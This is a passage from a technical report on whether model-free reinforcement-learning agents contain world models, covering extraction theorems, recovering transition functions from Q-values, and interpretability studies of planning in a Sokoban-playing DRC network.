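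Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case delta was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee for it. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents are also likely to fail completely at some goals.

However, the experiment's agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition function from experience and used the estimate to choose actions. The extraction procedure had no access to that estimate, so recovering it was a fair test of the procedure. But the experiment provides no evidence that model-free training produces a world model, because the designers built every agent to learn one.

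### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Santiago Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions partly at random and to agents that can't observe their whole environment, both of which are common in practice.

If the policy is random, the experimenter looks for the value of k at which "left" becomes the more probable opening action. Delta now has to be below 0.5, because an agent that chose its branch by tossing a coin would achieve every either-or goal at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing. The error bound for m attempts is:

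√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − delta) / (1 − 2 · delta) )

With 25 attempts and a delta of 0.1, this gives about 0.19 for P = 0.5, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.01 it gives about 0.087, nearly nine times P itself. Acting at random therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning its environment, but it can hide more of what the agent has or hasn't learned.

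In the extension to partial observation, the bound for random policies still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to S and go left as often as it needs to. After the opening action, moving at random is therefore as good as any other policy. The agent needs to know the probability only to choose its branch, and it may achieve the goal without finding out that it has.

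Cifuentes acknowledges that this setup is odd, because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent can't see. If the goals referred to observations, the result could fail. For example, an agent that can't tell L from R could achieve every goal about what it observes without knowing whether "left" leads to L or R. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly. The extension shows that the mathematics doesn't depend on full observation, but it leaves open what a robot with an ordinary camera and ordinary goals has to learn.

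Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 12 successes in 25 attempts" is short in English, but the formal goal lists every acceptable order of successes and failures, and the two branches together contain 2²⁵ sequences, more than 33 million. Each of Cifuentes's goals contains only two sequences: a run of r successes, with probability Pʳ, or a run of s failures, with probability (1 − P)ˢ.

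Suppose P is 0.3. Given a choice between one success and three failures in a row, the best agent picks the failures, because 0.7³ is 0.343. This shows that P is at most (1 − P)³, so P is at most about 0.318. Given a choice between one success and four failures in a row, it picks the success, because 0.7⁴ is 0.240. This shows that P is at least about 0.276. These two choices narrow P to a range of about 0.04. For a deterministic agent with a delta below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

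### Agents that adapt to changed environments

Richens and Everitt published an earlier theorem in 2024 about agents that adapt to changes in their environment instead of to new goals. They proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal world model, which includes information about which variables affect which others.

This requires strictly more knowledge than the theorem about goals does. Suppose a state consists of a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading, and turning on a heater raises both. The transition function gives the probability of each combination of temperature and reading after each action. Almost any such probabilities could arise whether the temperature affects the reading or the reading affects the temperature. An agent with an accurate transition function can plan for any goal in this room without knowing which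 is true. But if someone holds the thermometer over a candle, the agent needs to know which is true to tell that the room hasn't become warmer.

A transition function extracted from an agent's choices may not predict what happens after someone interferes with the environment. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to achieve many goals.

### "No model-free path"

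Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". An agent that meets the theorem's conditions must have learned how its environment behaves. But it can be model-free as this report uses the term, since Q-learning or policy gradients could produce a policy that meets the conditions and has no separate model module. In that sense the theorem is compatible with Brooks's claim that an agent doesn't need explicit representations.

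They also argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because designers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a model. This weakens only one of the reasons for leaving out an explicit world model, because designers who included one would still have to build and run it.

The proof shows that the policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues state that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The conference proceedings list their paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result more accurately than "need", which suggests use.

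A designer who knew the transition probabilities could build an agent by writing down the right opening action for each of the either-or goals, along with a simple rule for returning to S. The agent would only look up its actions, without calculating their results. An experimenter could still recover every probability from the agent's choices.

A network of limited size cannot store a list of this kind if it has to handle every goal up to a given depth, because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The network would need something more compact, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. But Richens and colleagues stress that the proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition. Requiring fewer goals makes the theorem apply to more agents, but it also makes a list of answers more feasible. Competence across a very wide range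 of goals is therefore better evidence of a compact internal model than meeting the theorem's minimum conditions, though nobody has proved that it guarantees one.

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a result that would go further. The alignment researcher John Wentworth hoped to prove that a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains both a world model and a search process. This claim about the system's structure was unproved when the post appeared. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem concerns what one can infer from behaviour. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a different debate, objecting that people who require reasoning systems to have world models confuse "the information a system has with the computation it performs".

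Published criticism has focused on the assumption of uniform competence. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that, for any delta below 1, any such agent that is not optimal does worse than delta allows on some goal at some depth. Intuitively, small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99% as well as the best policy on each of 100 sub-goals does only about 37% as well on the whole sequence, and less than 1% as well with 500 sub-goals.

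This casts doubt on whether setting deeper goals is enough to extract an ever more accurate model from an imperfect agent. It doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to a fixed depth. The extraction also uses only a few goals, which may not include the ones at which the agent fails.

Lu and colleagues propose to test one transition at a time. An agent completing a task on a website may depend heavily on one step, such as logging in, and can be wrong about parts of the site it never uses. Their procedure offers exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and their error bound for each transition the agent passes on is:

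1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2 · delta)) + delta · P(1 − P) / (1 − 2 · delta)

If n counts attempts, as it does in their algorithm, 25 attempts with a delta of 0.1 give a bound of about 0.055 for P = 0.5, roughly half of Richens and colleagues' 0.105. For P = 0.01, the bound is 0.025, slightly worse than Richens and colleagues' 0.021. The part that depends on P also doesn't shrink with more attempts. More importantly, the procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so people can use it to test an agent's knowledge of an environment they already understand, but not to learn about one they don't.

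An inspector may also care more about what the agent expects than about what is true. Richens and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so their procedure recovers that environment's real dynamics. They show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that one exists. The procedure can also miss knowledge, since an agent that has learned an accurate model but plans badly may make choices that don't reflect it.

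Two of the theorem's conditions exclude many practical cases. The agent must be able to return to a state and try again, so the theorem doesn't cover actions with irreversible results, such as a robot driving off a cliff. The agent must also accept goals as inputs and do well at many of them, but most of the model-free agents described so far learned to maximise a single reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that success at one task is weak evidence of an accurate model, even when the agent has a model module. A DQN agent trained on one Atari game has no input for an either-or goal, so anyone who wants to extract a transition function from it must start from something else, such as its Q-values.

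## Recovering a world model from an agent's values

Every Q-value depends partly on where an action leads, so someone who knows the rewards, the discount factor and the policy may be able to work backwards from an agent's Q-values to the transition function. Extraction from the policy alone requires an agent that accepts either-or goals and acts well. This method requires neither, but the experimenter must have access to the Q-values and not just the agent's choices.

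### What one goal reveals

If each action has only one possible result, an action's Q-value is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V(s′), where a state's value is the return the agent expects from there. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges this equation to get information about the next state:

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r) / gamma

In the four-state environment, "left" at S has a Q-value of 0.9 and earns no immediate reward. Dividing by the discount factor shows that it must lead to a state with a value of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. This rules out S, which has a value of 0.9, and G, which has a value of 0 because the episode ends there. L and R both have a value of 1, so either could be the next state. The same calculation for "right" gives the same two candidates, because the true table and the one with L and R swapped are value equivalent.

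One goal therefore gives a blurred transition function, in which "left" leads to "L or R". In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Richardson and Foerster show that training on several goals can remove the blur.

### Adding a second goal

Suppose the agent also learns Q-values for the goal of entering L, which gives a reward of 1. Each episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and G is still a dead end. When L is the goal, the agent goes left from S.

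The table gives, for each possible next state, the reward for entering it plus the discounted value of being there.

| Possible next state | Goal: enter G | Goal: enter L |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| L | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 |
| R | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0 |

The agent's Q-values for "left" at S are 0.9 for the first goal and 1 for the second. Only the row for L contains that pair, so "left" leads to L. The Q-values for "right" are 0.9 and 0, which match only the row for R, so "right" leads to R. "Forward" has the values 1 and 0 from both L and R, which match only the row for G, so it leads to G from either state. These eight Q-values are enough to recover the whole transition function without taking any steps in the environment.

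### When actions have random results

Matching rows no longer works if an action can lead to several states. Suppose "left" leads to L 80% of the time and to R otherwise. Its Q-values are then 0.9 and 0.8, a pair that belongs to no single state. (The row for S changes to 0.81 and 0.72, because the agent now reaches L less reliably.) The Q-values are averages over the possible next states, so each goal gives one equation:

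0.81 · P(S) + 0.9 · P(L) + 0.9 · P(R) + 1 · P(G) = 0.9

0.72 · P(S) + 1 · P(L) + 0 · P(R) + 0 · P(G) = 0.8

The true probabilities solve both equations, but so do 10% for S, 72.8% for L, 8.2% for R and 9% for G, which also add up to 100%. A third goal, entering R, rules out this false set, because it would give "left" a Q-value of 0.172 for that goal, while the true value is 0.2. Only the true probabilities satisfy all three equations and add up to 100%.

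In general, the equations for one state and action form a linear system:

M · P = Q

Here P is the unknown list of next-state probabilities, and Q is the list of the action's Q-values, one per goal. M is the table above with its rows and columns swapped, so it has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state. Its rank is the number of rows that can't be produced by scaling and adding earlier rows. If the rank equals the number of states, the system has at most one solution. A goal whose row can be produced that way adds no information about P, however long the agent trained on it.

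Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are enough, depending on what the analyst can assume about the environment:

| Assumption | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| Each action has one result | 1 |
| Each action has at most N results, and the analyst knows which are possible | N − 1 |
| Each action has at most N results, but the analyst doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
| Any action might lead to any state | The number of states |

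These counts hold for almost all reward functions, meaning that one chosen at random from a continuous range would work with probability 1. Hand-written rewards are often among the exceptions. According to the first row, one goal is enough in the original four-state environment, but the goal of entering G wasn't, because its reward is the same for L and R. Adding a reward of 0.01 for entering R would distinguish them, since "right" would then have a Q-value of 0.91 and "left" would still have 0.9. Letcher and colleagues conclude that dense rewards, which vary from state to state, force a Q-learner in a deterministic environment to encode the dynamics, while sparse rewards may not.

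Training on one goal with several discount factors or several policies cannot always replace training on more goals. In the four-state environment, if only G carried a reward, no choice of gamma would distinguish L from R.

The theorems require Q-values that are correct for the agent's policy, but the policy can be poor. They also show that Q-values can contain much more information about the environment than the agent's choices do. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent with only immediate goals reveals no transition probabilities. But if gamma is 0 and every state serves as a goal, the Q-value of an action for the goal L is the probability that the action leads to L, so the agent's Q-values form the transition table.

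### How accurate the Q-values have to be

Real Q-values are approximate. In a deterministic environment, small errors do no harm, because the analyst only has to pick the closest match. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the entries for any two next states, adding up the differences over all goals. In the two-goal table, the closest pair is R and G, with a distance of 0.1. The analyst recovers every transition correctly if the errors in each action's Q-values, also added up over the goals, stay below:

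Δ / (2 · (1 + gamma · m))

With m = 2 actions, this limit is about 0.018. The method may still work above it. For example, if the Q-values for "left" were 0.95 and 0.97 instead of 0.9 and 1, the total error would be 0.08, but L would still be the closest match.

When actions have random results, the recovered probabilities become gradually less accurate as the Q-values do. The size of the error depends on M, and can be large if two goals have nearly identical rows in M. In the best-behaved case, there is one goal for each state and the agent follows the same policy for every goal. If each action's Q-values have a total error of ε, the errors in the recovered probabilities then add up to at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.04 when ε is 0.01.

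### P-learning

Writing out M is practical only when the states fit in a list. For larger environments, the analyst can train a separate network to serve as the candidate model. A later version of the work, from June 2026, calls this procedure P-learning, because it turns Q-learning round. Q-learning takes transitions from the environment and adjusts the Q-values until the Bellman equation holds. P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the transition function instead:

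1. Pick a goal, a state and an action.
2. Let the candidate model propose a next state.
3. Add the reward for entering that state to its discounted value, as calculated from the agent's Q-values and policy.
4. Compare the total with the agent's Q-value for the original action, and change the model to reduce the difference.

If each action has one result and the values vary smoothly, the analyst can calculate which way to move the proposed state to close the gap. If results are random, the model outputs a distribution and the analyst samples from it. Neither version needs further steps in the environment.

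P-learning returns a model even when the goals don't determine the transition function. If the model is a table, P-learning converges to the best-fitting solution closest to its starting guess. Suppose the analyst has only the Q-values for entering G and starts from the guess that "left" leads to R. That guess is false, but it already satisfies the Bellman equation, so P-learning returns it unchanged. A low final error therefore doesn't show that the agent's values support the model. A simple check is to repeat the procedure from different starting guesses.

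### Experiments in FourRooms

The researchers first tested the approach in FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They trained agents with PQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and extracted a model from the Q-values. They used that model to calculate new policies for two goals the agents had never trained on, including reaching one cell while avoiding another that ended the episode without reward.

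| Version of FourRooms | Result of an action | Training goals | Return on the new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The chosen move | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | The chosen move half the time; otherwise a move at right angles to it | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | The chosen move, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

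The first two results agree with the theory, though the researchers made the extraction easier in both cases. In the deterministic version, they added random amounts to the rewards so that no two cells would look alike, and they assumed that each action had only one result. In the windy version, they restricted the possible next states to the current cell and its four neighbours. For five known possibilities, the theory requires four goals.

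The teleporting result is better than the theory guarantees. If any action might lead anywhere, the guarantee requires 68 goals. Even the theorem for actions with a limited number of possible results would require 31, since a teleporting cell has 16 possible destinations. The extraction probably did better because most moves in this version have only one result, and because probabilities can't be negative, which rules out many false solutions.

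Because these environments are small, the researchers solved the equations directly instead of using the gradual procedure above. FourRooms therefore tests whether the Q-values contain the information more than it tests whether P-learning works in practice.

### Experiments with continuous states

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. The researchers trained agents to move its fingertip to four positions, then used P-learning to recover how the joint angles and velocities change. The theory guarantees recovery in such environments only with infinitely many goals of this kind, so four goals gave no guarantee.

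The Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57. On the usual scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This is possible because P-learning relies on how the values of neighbouring states relate to one another. A network can overestimate returns across a region of states and still have values that identify the right next state.

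The candidate model's low error is less impressive than it looks. The model outputs the present state plus a learned correction, which starts close to zero. An arm moves little in one short time step, so predicting no change may already be fairly accurate.

The policies trained inside the extracted model are better evidence, because a model that predicted no movement would be useless for planning one. These policies came close to the optimal return on three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific pair of joint velocities. The velocity result is the most striking because the training goals concerned only position. But an agent has to take the fingertip's speed into account to predict how soon it will reach a position, so the values for position goals contain information about velocity.

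The researchers describe these results as generalisation capabilities hidden in the agent. However, the original agent couldn't have reached the new goals by itself. It supplied information about the dynamics, while the analyst extracted the model, wrote the new reward functions and ran a planning algorithm.

They also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten agents for each size. Agents with higher returns had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. The relationship also held during training, which is evidence that the accuracy comes from what the agent learned and not just from the extraction procedure. However, a larger network may learn better Q-values, which would both raise the return and improve the extraction, so the correlation doesn't show that better agents perform better because they use a model. It also comes from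 only one task and one training algorithm.

In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the researchers compared an agent trained on four positions with another trained on four velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this to suggest that agents trained on a few variables tend to encode the dynamics of all of them. But the models' nearly identical errors may also come from the extraction procedure, which was the same for both agents and used the same settings. Extracting a model from one agent with several procedures would help to separate these explanations.

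### What an analyst needs

P-learning needs the agent's reward functions, discount factor and policy, which its designers know but an outside inspector may not. The method also needs the state variables to be specified in advance. In Reacher these were joint angles and velocities, so the extracted predictions were about quantities the analyst already understood. For an agent that sees only camera images, the candidate model would have to predict whole images, or someone would first have to find suitable variables.

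The method doesn't yet cover partially observable environments, so it excludes many robots. It also requires Q-values, which PPO doesn't learn because its critic estimates the return from each state, not for each action in that state. The theory for continuous states with random transitions covers only agents whose policy is the same for every goal.

DQN learns Q-values, and a single goal can be enough to recover a world model in a deterministic game. But an Atari game has an enormous number of possible screens, many with almost the same value, so small errors in the Q-values could make the method pick the wrong one. Nobody has tested P-learning at that scale. Letcher and colleagues suggest writing out the full matrix only for up to about 100,000 states, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of states.

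Anyone who only wants a world model and can still interact with the environment would do better to train one directly, as Letcher and colleagues acknowledge. Extraction makes more sense for someone who wants to reuse an existing agent or find out what it has learned.

### The agent's model or the analyst's reconstruction

There is good reason to attribute the extracted model to the agent. P-learning uses no real transitions, so anything it gets right about the dynamics, beyond what the analyst assumed, must come from the agent's values and policy. This is enough to count as an implicit model in the sense used here.

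Recovering a world model from an agent's values doesn't show that the agent can make predictions. Suppose a Q-learner has a table for two goals, entering G and entering L. Its eight Q-values determine the whole transition function, so an analyst can use them to work out at once that the agent should go right to enter R. But the agent itself has no Q-values for that goal and has to learn them by trial and error. A neural network might be able to do what the analyst does, but we can't tell from its Q-values alone.

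Extraction also produces a model even if the agent has none. With at least as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values has exactly one best-fitting transition function, even if the values come from an untrained network. That function may include negative probabilities unless the analyst rules them out. An extracted model is therefore evidence about the agent only if it fits the Q-values closely and agrees with something outside the extraction, such as the real environment.

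This makes the method least reliable for finding an agent's mistakes, which is what an inspector would most want it for. Suppose the environment changes so that "left" now leads to R. With a step size of 0.5, a Q-learner that goes left once and updates both goals will lower its Q-value for entering L from 1 to 0.5, while the value for entering G stays at 0.9. An analyst who allows for chance, and assumes that "left" can lead only to L or R, will conclude that the agent expects each half the time. An analyst who assumes that every action has one result will find that S is the closest match and conclude that the agent expects "left" to leave it where it is. Both analysts would be mistaking a half-corrected Q-value for a belief about where "left" leads.

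## Looking for a model inside a model-free network

An analyst can reconstruct a transition function from an agent's choices or Q-values, but this doesn't show whether the network computes anything like it. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's activations while the agent acts. They need full access to the network and have to work out what thousands of unlabelled numbers stand for.

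### Probes, baselines and interventions

Suppose that in a variant of the four-state environment, "left" leads to L in some episodes and to R in others, and a coloured sign at S indicates which. Researchers want to know whether a trained network represents this. They record its activations at S over many episodes, label each recording "L" or "R", and train a probe on the recordings. A linear probe has one list of weights for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score:

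score for answer k = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of activations and wₖ is the list of weights for answer k. If the probe is usually right in new episodes, the activations contain the information.

But the sign's colour is part of the network's input, so the probe might be translating colours into destinations itself. A baseline probe on the raw input guards against this, as in Zhang's tests on Breakout. If the baseline does much worse, the network has put the information into a form that a simple probe can read. The information need not be new, since in a fully visible game the board and the network's weights together determine everything the agent will do.

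Even then, the agent may make no use of the information. An intervention tests this. Researchers can add the weights for "R" to the activations in an episode where "left" leads to L:

g → g + w_R

If the agent then acts as though "left" led to R, the information affects its behaviour. Researchers also need to try random changes of the same size, the control that Zhang's test of IRIS lacked.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

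The most thorough search of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Researchers usually study a version with a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, containing walls, four boxes and four targets. Moving into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

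Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained model-free agents on this game using a new recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which they introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square. The standard version runs its three layers three times before each action, and each pass through all three is called a tick. The researchers trained the network on reward alone, using a form of policy gradient with a critic, and no component had to predict the next board.

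After a billion steps, DRC solved 99% of unseen levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and I2A, an agent with a built-in model that looked 15 steps ahead, solved 84%. I2A's originally reported score was 90%, under somewhat different conditions. DRC also handled more boxes than it had trained on, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% with seven boxes.

Giving trained agents extra time produced the result that most suggested planning. Guez and colleagues made them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept running, and DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An agent with an ordinary recurrent network, whose memory has no grid layout, didn't improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in a retrained DRC this benefit appeared within the first 70 million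 training steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed extra time for them.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. In their view, a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should arguably count as planning, however it worked. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants a capable agent, but it doesn't help someone looking for a world model. Extra time could also help for reasons other than planning. For example, most information in DRC moves only one square per layer update, so a few more ticks might simply let learned rules of thumb take account of distant walls.

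### Reading the agent's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They required a planning agent to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. They trained their own DRC with three layers and three ticks, and it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

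They guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and chose two concepts to look for:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Both concepts describe the future, so the researchers could label a board only after watching the rest of the episode. They labeled 3,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. The smallest probe read only the 32 numbers stored for one square and had 160 weights, which limited its ability to compute a route itself.

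The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time without finding any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the range of scores across the four directions for probes of the second layer.

| Concept | Squares the probe reads | F1 from the network | F1 from the raw board |
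|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because its only input is whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The 3 × 3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the probes of the network still beat it by a large margin. Giving those probes the activations at neighbouring squares as well barely improves them, so the agent seems to store its plan for a square in the activations at that square.

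Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a timed list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a whole layer's memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, but even with 10,240 weights, the probes did only slightly better than the baseline. The agent's plan is therefore more like a map with arrows than a list of instructions, and the map often doesn't show which of several marked paths the agent will take first.

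When the researchers drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the routes grew forwards from the boxes, and in others backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. Some routes also changed in ways that looked like evaluation. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have shut the agent out of the part of the board it needed to reach. Over the following ticks, a longer, workable route replaced it. The researchers built these levels to make plans easy to see, so the examples don't establish how often the agent revises a plan in this way.

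In a larger test of 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The F1 scores for both concepts rose over the 15 ticks. These scores measure how well a plan matches what the agent later does, not how good the plan is, though the two should seldom differ much for an agent that solves nearly every ordinary level. Rising scores could also mean only that the network was settling on a decision, so the argument that it was searching depends partly on the examples of abandoned routes.

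### Changing the agent's plans

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. In one type, the agent had to walk to the part of the board containing the boxes, and in the other, it had to push a box to a target. They drew 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to get 200. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

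The intervention added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Control interventions used random vectors of similar size. The table gives average success rates over five trained probes and five random ones, with standard deviations.

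| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. One likely reason is that these levels have only two routes, so any disturbance that steers the agent off the short route may send it along the long one. This success makes the first layer's result for boxes fairly weak, at 56.2% for the probe's weights against 31.5% for random vectors. The third layer's result is much stronger, because random vectors there almost never redirected a box, while the probe's weights did so in four levels out of five.

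The decoded plans also changed when the researchers intervened by marking squares on the short route as "never". The new plans went through squares they hadn't marked. This is hard to explain if the arrows are only a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the network.

Bush and colleagues also report that the two concepts emerged in training at about the same time as the benefit from extra computation. This evidence is less persuasive, because many things about a network improve together early in training.

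### Tracing the plans to the weights

Probes and interventions establish that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but not how the network forms the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of this by studying the weights of another trained DRC.

The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and could read many of them without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. They found 59 channels that store routes, which they call path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others the more distant future, so the network can store two pushes that start from the same square at different times.

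To check these labels, they erased the information that selected channels carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

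The plans grow through kernels, small grids of weights that determine how the numbers on one square affect those on nearby squares. Consider a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The agent needs to push right from squares 1 to 5. In simplified form, the box-right channel fills in like this:

| Update | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | right | | | | right | |
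| After 1 | right | right | | right | right | |
| After 2 | right | right | right | right | right | |

At the start, kernels that respond to the image mark the box's square and the square from which a push would move the box onto the target. A forward kernel then extends the route from the box, since a box pushed right from square 1 will be on square 2. A backward kernel extends it from the target, since a box has to pass through square 4 to get to square 5. Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to extend a route straight ahead until something blocks it.

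Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. The same kernels that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it, which removes the route's last few squares and lets an alternative grow. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

In one large level, the network extended a route back from the target until it hit a wall, then retracted it and found another. When the researchers forced the negative numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to disappear next to a negative number. Making the number positive kept that part in place in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.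 The short-term figure may be lower because negative numbers in those channels have other uses, such as suppressing a competing route.

Another experiment is better evidence that Taufeeque and colleagues understood the mechanism, because their explanation predicted a mistake. DRC normally takes the shorter of two routes, although they found nothing in the path channels that measures length. They reasoned that it takes the shorter route because that route connects first. To test this, they placed two partly finished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

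The training reward included a small penalty for every step, so the agent's learned preference differs slightly from what the reward specified. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but knowing the transition function alone would not have revealed it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

The weights also show why probes can mislead. A probe gives weight to anything that helps it predict the plan, including channels that merely correlate with it. In a test on 10,000 recorded steps, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different action by editing its plan. For agent movements, editing the channels directly worked 53.2% of the time, while using a probe's weights worked only 20.7% of the time. For box movements the figures were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. The low figures for agent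 movements don't contradict the much higher ones from Bush and colleagues, who tested levels in which the agent had to walk some distance first. Taufeeque and colleagues included steps on which the agent was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels have little influence.

### How much of a transition model this is

The kernels encode part of Sokoban's transition function. They relate each push to the square where the box ends up, and the negative numbers encode that walls and other obstacles block the box. This is the kind of information in the "next state" column of the four-state environment, and the network learned it from reward alone.

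But it is only a piece of the transition function, which takes a whole board and an action and gives the next board. Nobody has found a part of DRC that does this. The kernels describe how one box moves, and the network applies them to all the boxes at once without laying out the sequence of boards that would result. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. They also couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter the plan for no reason they can identify. Bush and colleagues saw a plan disappear because it would have shut the agent out, and Taufeeque and colleagues' account of walls and competing routes doesn't explain this by itself.

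A more important limit for inspection is that both of Bush and colleagues' concepts concern what the agent is going to do. Someone reading the arrows can see which way the agent will push a box and, from the route, where the box will end up. They can't find out what would happen if the agent pushed a different box unless the network happens to be considering that. The kernels would give the answer for a single push, but a person would have to apply them, much as the analyst in the previous section had to do the planning that a Q-learner couldn't.

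Sokoban's rules are also unusually easy to encode. Every push has one certain result, so the network did not have to learn probabilities. The same rules apply on every square, so a network that uses the same weights at every position needs to learn them only once.

### Other networks and other games

DRC suits this kind of research because its memory is laid out like the board. Researchers correctly guessed that the numbers stored for each square would represent information about that square. Bush and colleagues point out that this is unlikely to hold for agents with ordinary fully connected networks, such as many that control simulated robots. For those agents, an analyst would have to search a whole layer at once, using probes with many more weights.

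The method also depends on guessing the right concepts. A failed probe may mean only that the researchers tested for the wrong concept, or that the network encodes the right one in a form a linear probe can't read. Sokoban is easy in this respect too, because anyone who has played it can list the facts a planner would need.

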